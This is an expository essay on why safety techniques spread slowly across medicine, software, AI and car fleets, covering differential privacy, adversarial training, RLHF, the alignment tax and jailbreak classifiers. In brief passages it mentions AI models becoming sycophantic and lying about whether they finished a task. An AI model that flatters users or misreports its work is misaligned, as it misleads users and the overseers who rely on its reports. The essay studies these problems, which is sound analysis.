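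A related framework, DART (Designing for Accelerated Translation), does address the question. *The Current and Evolving Role of Translational Research*, which presents it, argues against a single minimum level of evidence and proposes that the pace of adoption should follow

P = E × D / (R + C)

Here E is the strength of the evidence, D is demand, C is cost, and R is the risk of using the innovation divided by the risk of carrying on without it. Including the risk of carrying on is an improvement, because the existing practice may be the dangerous one, as it was with front sleeping. Demand is a worse guide. Ivermectin was in great demand during the COVID-19 pandemic, so the formula would have sped up its use even though it did not work against the disease. It would also have slowed the life-saving advice to put babies to sleep on their backs, because few parents were asking for it in 1970.

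Comparing the consequences of the two mistakes gives a clearer rule. Suppose a decisive trial will take T years. If the technique works, adopting it now gains a benefit B in each of those years. If it doesn't, adopting it now does harm H every year until people stop using it, L years from now. With p as the probability that it works, adopting now is better when

p × B × T > (1 − p) × H × L

Take a technique that would save 20 lives a year if it works, and a trial that lasts three years. The table gives the lowest probability of success at which adopting now is worthwhile:

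| Lives lost per year if it doesn't work | Mistaken use ends with the trial | Mistaken use lasts 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 17% |

How long it takes to abandon a mistake matters as much as the harm it does each year. In a lecture on FAST, Proctor (2022) argued that people can act on much evidence even when uncertainty is moderately high, if they re-evaluate it often. That condition is hard to meet. Any individual doctor could easily stop using lidocaine, yet the profession took decades to do so. Brownson, Iwelunmor and colleagues (2025), in *So what?*, treat removing ineffective practices as a separate task from adopting good ones.

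The rule also depends on the waiting period producing an answer. Waiting for GISSI and ISIS-II produced one, because both trials were large enough to settle the question. The 16 years without a published study of sleeping position produced none, and a delay like that only does harm. Thomson and colleagues value the time a delay gives for adaptation, which is a reason to prepare during the wait but doesn't justify asking for more proof.

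The rule also rests on the assumption that the harm from waiting builds up evenly, which is not always true. In COVID-19 figures that Proctor presented, a one-week delay in control measures raised deaths from 482 to a projected 1,304, and a two-week delay raised them to 3,292. When a danger is growing this fast, even a short trial can do more harm than good.

### When to ask for less proof, and when for more

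A technique should need less proof when it is cheap and easy to reverse, and when it may prevent severe harm. It should need even less if current practice is untested, or if nobody is running a study that would settle whether the technique works. Advice on infant sleeping position met all these conditions in 1970.

A severe enough danger can justify early use even of costly and risky treatments. Hanney and colleagues cite research showing that the American drug regulator accepted applications for almost all AIDS drugs before companies had completed large trials. Doctors have also been quick to give multiple sclerosis drugs to children, despite few trials in that age group. *Disproportionate pace of evidence-based care implementation in pediatric-onset multiple sclerosis* (Gambrah-Lyles, Cole and Ramsey, 2026) attributes this partly to the disease's aggressive early course in children. Doctors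 can also tell from scans and relapses whether a drug is working, so they should catch any mistake sooner.

It is worth waiting for more proof when a technique could do serious harm, when users would struggle to notice that it had failed, or when adoption would be hard to undo, either because of the expense or because adoption would end the trials that could expose a mistake. Caution is also warranted when the evidence comes from small trials or indirect measures of success, such as a steadier heartbeat. If a large trial is already under way and waiting would do only modest harm, as with a treatment that adds little to existing care, decision-makers should usually wait for the result.

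## Making a technique usable: software and machine learning

A technique that works in a published test may still be useless to most practitioners because it runs too slowly or because only its inventors know how to operate it. The maturation lag is the time spent fixing such problems.

Drawing on experience at the American engineering company TRW, Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, ranked research results by how readily the company's software developers adopted them. Papers that merely addressed an important problem ranked lowest. Developers were more interested in results that solved the whole problem and came in a version fit for production use. They most readily adopted techniques that had already worked on a similar project, especially if experienced users were available to help.

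Some delays in software are due to slow uptake rather than immaturity. Boehm compared ten lessons about running software projects, such as writing testable requirements, with 50 student papers about recent projects in the Los Angeles area. The project teams had ignored the lessons about half the time, although all ten came from an article published 18 years earlier, in 1961. Writing testable requirements takes no new tools, so the delay was mostly uptake lag.

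### Redwine and Riddle's seventeen years

The best-known estimate of how long software techniques take to mature comes from *Software Technology Maturation* (Redwine and Riddle, 1985). The US Department of Defense was worried that new techniques were reaching its large software projects too slowly. According to *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security* (Locklear, 2019), Redwine and Riddle used fourteen case studies by specialists. The cases included the Unix operating system, structured programming (building programs from a few standard patterns), formal verification (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification) and an Air Force regulation on acquiring software.

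They divided each history into six phases. The table's last column gives the dates Shaw and Clements later assigned to research on software architecture, the study of how to structure large programs, in *The Golden Age of Software Architecture* (2006).

| Phase | What ends it | Software architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | A key idea or a clear statement of the problem | 1985–1994 |
| Concept formulation | A clear solution, in a paper or demonstration | 1992–1996 |
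| Development and extension | A version that people can use | 1995–2000 |
| Internal enhancement and exploration | Use outside the group that developed it | 1996–2003 |
| External enhancement and exploration | Substantial evidence of its value | From 1998 |
| Popularisation | Milestones at 40% and 70% of the community | From 2000 |

Redwine and Riddle found that a technology took 11 to 23 years, with a mean of 17, to go from concept formulation to being ready for popularisation. Once developed, it took an average of 7.5 years to become widely available, a period probably included in the 17. Shaw (2002), in *What makes good research in software engineering?*, estimates from the same data that concept formulation and development take around 10 years, which leaves about 7 for the later phases.

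The maturation lag starts at the end of concept formulation, when the idea has been demonstrated, so it averaged between 7.5 and 17 years in these cases. The upper figure matches medicine's seventeen years only by coincidence, because the medical figure measures the time to 50% use, while the software figure stops before 40% of developers have adopted the technology.

Here too, the measured time depends on which event starts the count. Locklear counts the 11 to 23 years from basic research, while Shaw and another software engineering researcher, Pfleeger, count them from concept formulation. Software architecture took 15 years to reach the start of popularisation if counted from basic research, and 8 if counted from concept formulation.

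Pfleeger (1999), in *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering*, criticises Redwine and Riddle for defining "technology" too loosely. They included processes, standards and products, so a single operating system and the whole field of compiler construction each counted as one case. A field contains many techniques that mature at different times, so its date of maturity depends on which technique an analyst chooses. Pfleeger also objects to measuring adoption across the entire software community, because many techniques suit only some developers. A technique for building a series of similar products could be used by everyone who needs it and still never reach 40% of that community.

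The mean also excludes technologies that were still maturing. By Locklear's account, only six of the fourteen had reached popularisation by 1985, and including the other eight would probably raise the mean. Redwine and Riddle acknowledged that they had too few cases to establish a typical time, and that one technology's history is a poor guide to another's.

*Impact of Software Engineering Research in Practice* (Kotti, Gousios and Spinellis, 2022) cites earlier work in which some ideas took up to 15 to 20 years and needed extensive re-engineering. That earlier work also suggests that adoption is faster when researchers move between universities and companies. Kotti and colleagues also surveyed researchers who had written highly cited and prize-winning papers. The main reasons such research had little practical effect were a lack of funding and solutions that cost more than they were worth.

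### Memory-safe programming

Programmers who use the languages C and C++ manage memory largely by hand. If a program reserves space for ten items and then writes an eleventh, it may overwrite unrelated data, and an attacker who controls the eleventh item can sometimes take over the machine. A program may also keep using memory after releasing it, which can be just as dangerous. Memory-safe languages prevent both kinds of bug.

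In 1960, John McCarthy's paper on the language Lisp described how a computer could automatically find and reclaim unused memory. This method, now called garbage collection, predates C, which appeared in the early 1970s. Java, released in 1995, made garbage collection and automatic checks on array limits familiar to millions of programmers. But garbage collection uses extra memory and can pause a program at awkward moments, so it was poorly suited to operating systems and device drivers, where memory bugs do some of the worst damage.

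Those programs needed safety without a garbage collector. In 2002, researchers at AT&T and Cornell University described Cyclone, a safe dialect of C that partly met this need but was never widely used. Graydon Hoare began work on Rust in 2006, and its first stable version came out in 2015. In Rust, each piece of data has one owner, and the program frees the memory when the owner is finished with it. Other parts of the program can borrow the data, but while one part can change it, no other part may read or change it. The compiler, which translates the programmer's text into machine instructions, rejects ordinary Rust code that breaks these rules.

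Google's Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code around 2019. Help Net Security's *The number of Android memory safety vulnerabilities has tumbled, and here’s why* quotes the team attributing the decision to the rising cost and complexity of dealing with memory bugs. Android 13, released in 2022, was the first version in which most new code was memory-safe. Much of that code was in Java and Kotlin, and IT World Canada reports that Rust made up 21% of the new native code, the kind previously written in C or C++. Memory-safe languages became the majority of new Android code 62 years after the Lisp paper and 7 years after the first stable version of Rust.

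The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities found in Android each year fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, according to Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022). Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 35% over the same period. Google (2024) reported that the share had fallen to 24% by 2024, and Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025) puts it below 20% in 2025.

The fall in memory bugs' share of Android vulnerabilities exaggerates the improvement, because part of it came from a rise in other vulnerabilities. The shares imply that these rose from about 70 in 2019 to about 158 in 2022. If they had stayed at 70, memory bugs would still have made up 55% of the total in 2022. The 62% fall in the number of memory bugs is a better measure.

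Google warns that the change of language may not have caused the fall, but a direct comparison of the code suggests that it probably did. Vander Stoep reports one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, which Google fixed before release. Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 per million lines. People have had much longer to find bugs in the older code, so the comparison favours Rust. But even if the Rust code contained twenty such vulnerabilities, it would have 1/250 as many per line as the C and C++ code.

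More surprisingly, development in the safer language was also faster. Compared with C++ changes of similar size, Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. Among medium and large changes, developers had to roll back Rust code about a quarter as often. Many developers worked in both languages, but the languages were not assigned at random, and C++ changes may more often involve old and complicated code, so some of the difference may come from the work rather than the language.

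Review times improved most between 2023 and 2024, which Vander Stoep tentatively attributes to the team's growing expertise. A technique matures partly inside each organisation, as staff learn to use it, so a company that tried Rust for a few months could easily have missed this benefit. Adoption elsewhere is far from complete. More than half of critical open-source projects are written in memory-unsafe languages, according to a 2024 report by American government agencies cited by Cybersecurity Dive.

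### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about an individual from published statistics, by adding random noise to the results. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2006) introduced the idea in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

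Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

With ε = 0.1, one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.105. An observer therefore learns very little about that person from the result.

To publish a count this way, a statistician adds noise with an average size of 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, the average error is 10, which hardly matters for a city but makes the count for a village of 30 people nearly useless. Privacy losses also add up, so publishing ten such counts about the same people raises the total ε to 1.

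The US Census Bureau used a variant of differential privacy in 2008 for OnTheMap, an online map of where people live and work. The first mass-market uses came later. In 2014 Google described RAPPOR, a system for collecting statistics from Chrome users, and in 2016 Apple introduced differential privacy on iPhones. Both companies wanted to know how common certain settings or words were among millions of users, and the noise largely averages out over that many people.

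The 2020 US census was much harder, because it had to produce accurate figures for small places as well as large ones. The Census Bureau published the first detailed results protected by differential privacy in August 2021, 15 years after the original paper. An internal experiment had helped persuade the Bureau that its older methods were inadequate. Its staff reconstructed individual records from published 2010 census tables alone, matched them with commercial data, and confirmed the identities of about 52 million people. Ruggles and Van Riper (2022) objected that random guessing would have reconstructed many of the records equally well.

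By then the mathematics was more than a decade old, but much of what the Bureau needed to apply it did not exist. *Issues Encountered Deploying Differential Privacy* (Garfinkel, Abowd and Powazek, 2018) reports a shortage of qualified staff, a lack of tools for checking that the software was correct, and difficulty choosing ε. The Bureau eventually set ε at 19.61 for the data used to draw electoral districts. The formal guarantee at that level is very weak on its own, since e^19.61 is more than 300 million, but the noise may protect people from realistic attacks much better than this suggests.

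Applying differential privacy to machine learning required another technical step. Abadi, Chu and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, limited how much each training example could change a model and added noise to every update. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their model reached 73% accuracy with ε = 8, compared with about 80% without privacy. The loss in performance is still large for language models. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy from the start, and said that it performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

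In 2026, differential privacy is an established tool for official statistics and for collecting data from phones and browsers, but it has not become a standard part of training the most capable AI models.

### Adversarial training

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that changes too small for people to notice could make an image classifier mislabel a picture. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy found a quick way to produce such pictures and included them in a model's training, a technique called adversarial training. It cut one model's error rate on altered pictures of handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%.

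That version offered little protection against stronger attacks. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set a more demanding goal:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, θ stands for the model's parameters, and L measures how wrong the model's answer is. The inner part searches for the most damaging change δ of size at most ε (unrelated to the ε of differential privacy). The outer part adjusts the parameters so that the model does as well as possible despite that change.

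Finding a damaging change to a picture takes several steps, each requiring a full forward and backward pass through the network. With seven steps, plus the pass that updates the model, training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 3.5% to 45.8%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 95.2% to 87.3%.

By 2018, adversarial training had better evidence behind it than most of its rivals. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference accepted that year. Its attacks broke six completely and one partly, but the adversarial training method of Madry and colleagues withstood them. Developers still did not make adversarial training a general default.

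The extra computation that adversarial training requires was an obstacle, but it can't fully explain why the technique spread slowly. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2019) showed how to avoid most of that computation by reusing calculations from ordinary training. If computation had been the main obstacle, adversarial training should have spread quickly after that.

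The loss of ordinary accuracy and the narrow guarantee probably mattered more. Most people who use an image classifier never attack it, so they would notice only that it made more mistakes. The training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that training against several kinds at once gave less protection against each than training against that kind alone. Few products needed the specific protection that adversarial training offered. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that real attackers seldom need their changes to be invisible. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter, for example, can crop it or draw on it.

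Adversarial training has improved since then, but by 2024 the best published accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was about 74%, which is still too low for a system whose safety depends on it. In 2026, the technique in its original form remains specialised. Developers of language models use the broader idea of training a model on attacks that have fooled it. This training comes with no guarantee like the one for small changes to a picture, because there is no agreed limit on what a user can type.

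### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high reward. Nobody can write a formula for rewarding a helpful answer or a good summary, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements to build the reward.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed that this could work with modern neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and chose the better one. The researchers then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. If r(A) and r(B) are its scores for two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

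P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The learning program then practises using scores from the reward model, which can rate far more attempts than people could. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

Applying the method to language took several more steps. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used it on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. After training on 60,000 comparisons of summaries, the model had mostly learned to copy sentences from the original text. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used larger models and closer supervision of the human judges. People preferred the summaries of a model trained with RLHF to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only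 learned to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43%.

*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to general instructions and introduced InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. InstructGPT lost some accuracy on standard language tests, an example of an alignment tax (the extra cost, delay or loss of performance that a safety technique imposes on an AI developer). Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by mixing in some of the original training.

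OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default for its paying software customers in January 2022. According to its later list of models, however, the main versions it offered until November were trained on highly rated examples without reinforcement learning. ChatGPT, which used RLHF, came out on 30 November 2022, about five and a half years after the paper by Christiano and colleagues.

That is half the shortest time Redwine and Riddle found, but the count starts at a later stage, with a working demonstration on modern neural networks. Knox and Stone had trained programs on human feedback in 2008, using a system called TAMER. Counting from 2008 gives 14 years, well within Redwine and Riddle's range.

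RLHF needed little computation. For the largest InstructGPT model, the extra training took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. In 2017, researchers lacked a language model good enough to be worth steering. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, along with its first commercial service for software developers, and those customers wanted a model that followed instructions. OpenAI also employed many of the researchers who had developed the method, so it did not have to wait for outside engineers to learn it.

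The method has since become easier to use. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train a model on human comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In 2026, training on preferences is a routine step in building AI assistants, usually alongside feedback from other AI models and automatic checks of mathematics and programming answers.

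OpenAI had a commercial reason to use RLHF, apart from any interest in safety, because customers could see that it improved the model's answers. AI developers had no comparable reason to use differential privacy or adversarial training.

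## Why preventive measures spread slowly

An organisation can leave a safety technique unused even when the technique works and the organisation can afford it. Much of this delay depends on who pays for the technique and who gains from it. The problem is worst for preventive measures, because users seldom see the harm that was avoided.

### Rogers's five attributes

The sociologist Everett Rogers, in *Diffusion of Innovations* (2003), lists five attributes that affect how fast a new idea spreads. The last column of the table gives a difficulty that each attribute can raise for a preventive measure.

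| Attribute | Meaning | Possible difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | How much better it seems than what it replaces | The benefit comes later, if at all |
| Compatibility | How well it fits people's values, experience and needs | It may conflict with a goal they already have |
| Complexity | How hard it is to understand and use | The cause of the harm may be invisible |
| Trialability | Whether people can try it on a small scale | A short trial seldom shows any difference |
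| Observability | How easily other people can see the results | Nobody sees an accident that did not happen |

Rogers explains the slow spread of preventive innovations in terms of relative advantage and observability. In the 1983 edition of *Diffusion of Innovations*, he gives seat belts, insurance and vaccination as examples, and says their advantage is hard to demonstrate because it comes at some unknown future time.

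Preventive measures are also hard to evaluate by trying them out. Suppose a device halves a factory's yearly risk of fire, from 2% to 1%. A manager who tries it for a year will probably see no fire, but would probably have seen none without it either.

The evidence for the five attributes is decent but uneven. According to the 1983 edition, they explained 49% to 87% of the variation in adoption rates. However, most participants in the studies of relative advantage were American commercial farmers, who had unusually strong financial reasons to care about it. A review of 75 studies also found less support for observability and trialability than for the other three, which weakens part of the argument about prevention.

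One survey seems to contradict Rogers. In *Recognizing the preventive quality in the adoption of innovations*, Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen (2023) asked 284 visitors to a Finnish electricity company's website whether they would rent a panel in a solar park or buy a solar electricity contract. The preventive quality of solar power, its help in limiting climate change, was the strongest predictor of wanting to sign up, although the researchers had expected it to put people off.

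But everyone in the survey was judging the same kind of product, so the result cannot show whether preventive products spread more slowly than others. It suggests only that people who value prevention are keener on solar power. The survey also measured intentions, which people can state without acting on them.

### Anaesthesia and antisepsis

The best-known comparison comes from nineteenth-century surgery. On 16 October 1846, the dentist William Morton used ether to anaesthetise a patient at Massachusetts General Hospital. *Slow Ideas* (Gawande, 2013) reports that surgeons in Paris and London were using ether by mid-December, and surgeons in most regions of the world by the following June. Within seven years, almost every hospital in America and Britain had adopted anaesthesia.

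Hospitals that adopted anaesthesia did not necessarily use it for every patient. According to NYU's summary of *A Calculus of Suffering*, a history of the period, surgeons thought that women, white people and the rich felt more pain than men, other races and the poor, and chose whom to anaesthetise on that basis.

Infection was the other great danger of surgery, killing as many as half of the patients who had major operations. In 1867 Joseph Lister, a surgeon in Glasgow, published a method of preventing it by using carbolic acid to kill germs on wounds, hands and instruments. Two decades later, surgeons at Massachusetts General Hospital soaked their instruments in the acid but barely washed their hands, and they still operated in coats stiff with old blood. Gawande estimates that Lister's recommendations took a generation to become routine.

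The end date is hard to fix, because the technique kept changing. Worboys (2013), in *Joseph Lister and the performance of antiseptic surgery*, notes that many surgeons adopted only parts of it. Pennington recounts in *Listerism, its decline and its persistence* that surgeons increasingly called their new methods "aseptic" during the 1890s. Asepsis means keeping germs out of the wound altogether, for example with sterile gowns and heated instruments.

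Gawande doubts that money or complexity explains why anaesthesia spread faster than antisepsis. Fewer deaths should have attracted paying patients just as painless surgery did, and anaesthesia was complex too, since early ether inhalers needed constant adjustment. He points to two other differences. Pain was visible and immediate, whereas germs were invisible and did their damage days later. Anaesthesia also made surgeons' work calmer, while the carbolic acid used as an antiseptic burned their hands.

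A rival explanation is that surgeons had good reasons to doubt Lister. *Statistics and the British controversy about the effects of Joseph Lister's system* (Tröhler, 2014) examines the figures Lister published in 1870. Before he introduced antisepsis, 16 of 35 amputation patients died; afterwards, 6 of 40 did. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, but death rates at the hospital had always varied widely from year to year, and other things had changed as well. Lister also left out 1865, saying that the records were imperfect. That year, only 9% of arm amputation patients across the whole hospital died.

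One comparison does favour Lister, although his sample was very small. Between 1867 and 1869, yearly death rates after arm amputations ranged from 34% to 60% across the hospital, while Lister lost 1 patient out of 12.

Lister's rivals had impressive results too. In 1882 Lawson Tait, who relied on strict cleanliness, reported only 3 deaths in 100 operations to remove ovaries. *The Lancet* repeatedly suggested setting aside a hospital ward to compare methods, but nobody seems to have done so. Lister preferred case histories and laboratory results to statistics, according to McGill's *No time for statistics*. His method was also slow and expensive, and he often revised it, so surgeons who tried it and failed could not easily tell whether they had made a mistake.

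This explains why surgeons hesitated over carbolic acid. It explains less well why they operated with dirty hands and coats, because Tait's results supported cleanliness. Incentives don't fully explain the delay either, since surgeons in continental Europe accepted Lister's method more readily than British surgeons did, although the acid presumably burned their hands just as badly. Tröhler suggests that German and Swiss surgeons were more comfortable with ideas from the laboratory.

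The two explanations also overlap. One patient who stayed silent during surgery was enough to show that ether worked. A surgeon would need about 70 patients, split between the old method and the new, to reliably detect a fall in deaths from 45% to 15%. A benefit that is hard to see therefore lengthens both the evidence lag and the uptake lag, and comparing only two techniques cannot show how much each contributed to the delay.

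Modern childbirth is a better test because the evidence is much stronger. Holding a newborn against the mother's skin keeps it warm, costs nothing, and cuts deaths among small or premature babies by a third. At a hospital in northern India, Gawande met an experienced nurse who had learned this in a class but had wrapped a baby separately because the mother said she was too cold. The baby looked fine. If it had fallen ill later, it would have been at home, where the nurse would not have seen it. In the few hospitals Gawande visited, only 4% of birth attendants washed their hands properly before deliveries. Severe overwork surely contributed, but few of them would have doubted that washing hands prevents infection.

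### When adoption pays

Suppose a company is considering a technique that costs c and lowers the probability of an accident by Δp. The accident would do harm H, and the company would bear a share s of it. If the company considers only its own finances, it should adopt the technique when

s × Δp × H > c

If an accident would do $10 billion of harm, a $5 million technique that lowers its probability by 0.001 prevents $10 million of harm on average, twice what it costs. But a company that would bear 5% of the harm saves itself only $0.5 million, so it doesn't adopt the technique. It would do so if it bore more than half of the harm, or if the technique cost less than $0.5 million.

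A company could realistically bear only 5% of the harm from a very large accident. If it is worth $500 million, it cannot lose more than that, which is 5% of a $10 billion accident. Any harm beyond the amount that would bankrupt the company gives it no additional financial reason to prevent the accident. If the accident did $100 billion of harm instead, the technique would prevent $100 million of harm on average, but the company would still save only $0.5 million.

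Delay weakens the incentive further. Rogers (2002), in *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, attributes the slow spread of prevention partly to delayed rewards. If the accident would happen ten years from now and the company discounts future money at 10% a year, the $0.5 million saving is worth only about $0.19 million today.

People act on what they believe Δp to be, which may be far from its true value. In the Peruvian village of Los Molinos, a health worker spent two years urging 200 families to boil their drinking water and persuaded 11. The families would have borne the harm themselves, so s was high. But many did not believe in germs, and one woman asked how creatures too small to see could hurt a grown person. By local custom, boiled water was also meant only for sick people.

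The British Navy probably failed to prevent scurvy for a similar reason, because it did not know which remedy to believe. In 1601 Captain James Lancaster gave sailors on one of four ships lemon juice every day, and they stayed healthy. On the other three ships, 110 of 278 sailors had died of scurvy by the halfway point of the voyage. The navy did not adopt citrus juice until 1795, although scurvy was killing its crews. Rogers mentions that citrus had to compete with other remedies and that reports from Captain Cook's voyages did not support it.

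The inequality also leaves out benefits that have nothing to do with the accident. If b is the value of those benefits to the adopter, the condition becomes

s × Δp × H + b > c

For anaesthesia, b was large, because surgeons could work slowly on a patient who lay still. For antisepsis it was probably negative at first.

When b is large, organisations may not wait for proof. The number of CT scanners in American hospitals and clinics rose from 6 in 1973 to 1,471 in 1980, although each cost more than half a million dollars and there was no formal, detailed proof that they were safe and effective. The 1983 edition of *Diffusion of Innovations* notes that federal agencies reimbursed much of the cost through patients' fees, and that some hospitals may have bought scanners for prestige. According to Pfleeger, many companies also adopted the Capability Maturity Model, a scheme for improving software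 development, well before researchers began to measure its effects.

### The alignment tax

For an AI developer, c is a safety technique's alignment tax, meaning the money, time and performance the developer gives up to use it. The tax varies greatly, from small for RLHF to large for adversarial training.

More recent measurements come from safeguards against misuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic described separate models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers for dangerous material, such as help with chemical weapons. In automated tests, these classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get round the main model's safety training from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and made it refuse about one more request in every 260.

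In January 2026 Anthropic reported a version that added about 1% to the computation. A check that uses little computation screens every conversation and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year on running its models, this would reduce the alignment tax from $237 million to about $10 million. The alignment tax measured on a technique's first version may therefore be much higher than what developers eventually pay.

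Other safety training still makes models less capable. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang, Hu and colleagues trained reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. These models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, became safer but worse at reasoning.

Measurements of computation and accuracy also leave out delay, which may be the largest part of the tax. If a safety test postpones a release by a month, the developer loses a month's sales of the new model and may lose customers to a competitor.

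### Techniques that improve the product

Some safety techniques bring developers benefits that outweigh the burden of adopting them. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Gleave (2025), who leads the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that researchers should aim for techniques so good that every developer wants them. He gives RLHF as the model. No law requires it, but a developer that did without it would be at a disadvantage. Rust is another example, because Google's code reviews are faster with it.

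Gleave argues that because several companies in different countries now build highly capable models, people who want to misuse AI will choose the least protected one. Without widespread international regulation, a technique that only the most careful companies use leaves that model as dangerous as before. But a technique that gives developers a competitive advantage can reach even those who care little about safety.

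This is a good reason to prefer such techniques where they exist. They don't have to be free. In the $5 million example, the company would adopt the technique if its other benefits were worth just over $4.5 million.

But customers reward only what they notice. Gleave thinks many people would accept a slightly less capable model if it did not lie about whether it had finished a task. They cannot see how models compare on honesty, though, which is another example of Rogers's observability problem. Published comparisons would help.

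Commercial pressure can also push a safety technique in the wrong direction. Developers may adopt RLHF for its commercial benefits, but it trains models to give answers that people prefer, and people often prefer flattery. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it had become too sycophantic.

Customer demand is least likely to spread safeguards against rare catastrophes. A safeguard that stops someone from building a biological weapon gives ordinary customers nothing they would notice, except an occasional mistaken refusal. Some developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have added such safeguards anyway, so they evidently consider more than immediate sales. According to Gleave, not every developer has done so. Adoption by the rest will probably depend on a lower alignment tax, or on rules and liability.

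## Replacing what is already in use: the vehicle fleet

Even after every manufacturer has adopted a safety technique, the turnover lag remains because people keep using older equipment. American cars are a good case for measuring this lag because the states register every vehicle and the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a research organisation linked to the insurance industry, tracks which models have which features.

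### Electronic stability control

Electronic stability control (ESC) detects when a car is starting to skid and brakes individual wheels to bring it back on course. It reached the American market in model year 1995. By model year 2004 it was standard on 23% of models and optional on another 14%, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024).

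Those percentages overstate how many drivers had ESC, because carmakers put it first on luxury models, which sell in small numbers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated that only 7.4% of vehicles sold in 2003 had ESC, according to Automotive Fleet. The same report cites an early estimate by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, HLDI's parent organisation, that ESC cut the risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash by 56%.

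In April 2007, NHTSA issued a rule that phased in ESC on new vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (NHTSA, 2007) and made it compulsory on all of them from September 2011. Most carmakers were ahead of the deadline. The last models to get standard ESC were very large pickup trucks above the weight limit, which had it by model year 2017.

| Year | New models with ESC standard or optional | Registered vehicles with ESC standard or optional |
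|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 14% | 1–2% |
| 2004 | 37% | 7% |
| 2010 | 95% | 27% |
| 2014 | 100% | 47% |
| 2019 | 100% | 69% |
| 2023 | 100% | 80% |

HLDI forecasts that the share of registered vehicles will reach 95% in 2034, which is 39 years after ESC first went on sale and 23 years after it became compulsory. (The real share is somewhat lower, because some buyers declined ESC when it was optional.)

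The turnover lag depends heavily on what share of vehicles is used as the threshold. More than half of new models offered electronic stability control (ESC) by 2006, when it was standard on 40% and optional on 15% (Automotive Fleet, 2006). Half of registered vehicles had it by about 2015, roughly nine years later. New models reached 95% in model year 2010, and registered vehicles are expected to reach it in 2034, a lag of 24 years.

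### How HLDI makes its forecasts

HLDI combines registration records with its list of the features on each model. In simplified form, the share of vehicles with a feature in year t is

S(t) = Σₘ N(m, t) × f(m) / Σₘ N(m, t)

Here N(m, t) is the number of vehicles from model year m that are still registered in year t, and f(m) is the share of that model year with the feature. HLDI can look up both for past years but has to project them for future years.

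The number of vehicles depends on sales and scrappage. *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2012), from the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), assumed sales of 10 million new vehicles a year. Later bulletins extend the sales trend of the previous 30 years, which in 2024 meant growth of 0.7% a year. HLDI estimates scrappage from the fraction of vehicles of each age that usually drops off the register within a year. For example, 13.57 million vehicles from model year 2008 were registered in 2010. About 1.46% of vehicles that age disappear within a year, so HLDI predicted 13.37 million for 2011. It repeats this step for every model year up to 2050.

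HLDI projects f(m) by fitting an S-shaped curve to the feature's past spread. This projection is the weakest part of the forecast when carmakers can choose whether to install the feature. In 2017 HLDI expected about 5% of vehicles to have automatic emergency braking by 2021, but it later estimated the actual share at 18%. Every new car has ESC, so its forecast depends almost entirely on how fast old cars leave the fleet.

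HLDI treats a feature's spread through the fleet as complete at 95% because no feature in its records has reached 100%. Perhaps none will, since some people keep old cars as collectables.

### The arithmetic of replacement

Suppose every new car has a certain feature from today, the fleet stays the same size, and owners replace one fifteenth of it each year. How long the feature takes to reach 95% of cars depends on which cars owners scrap.

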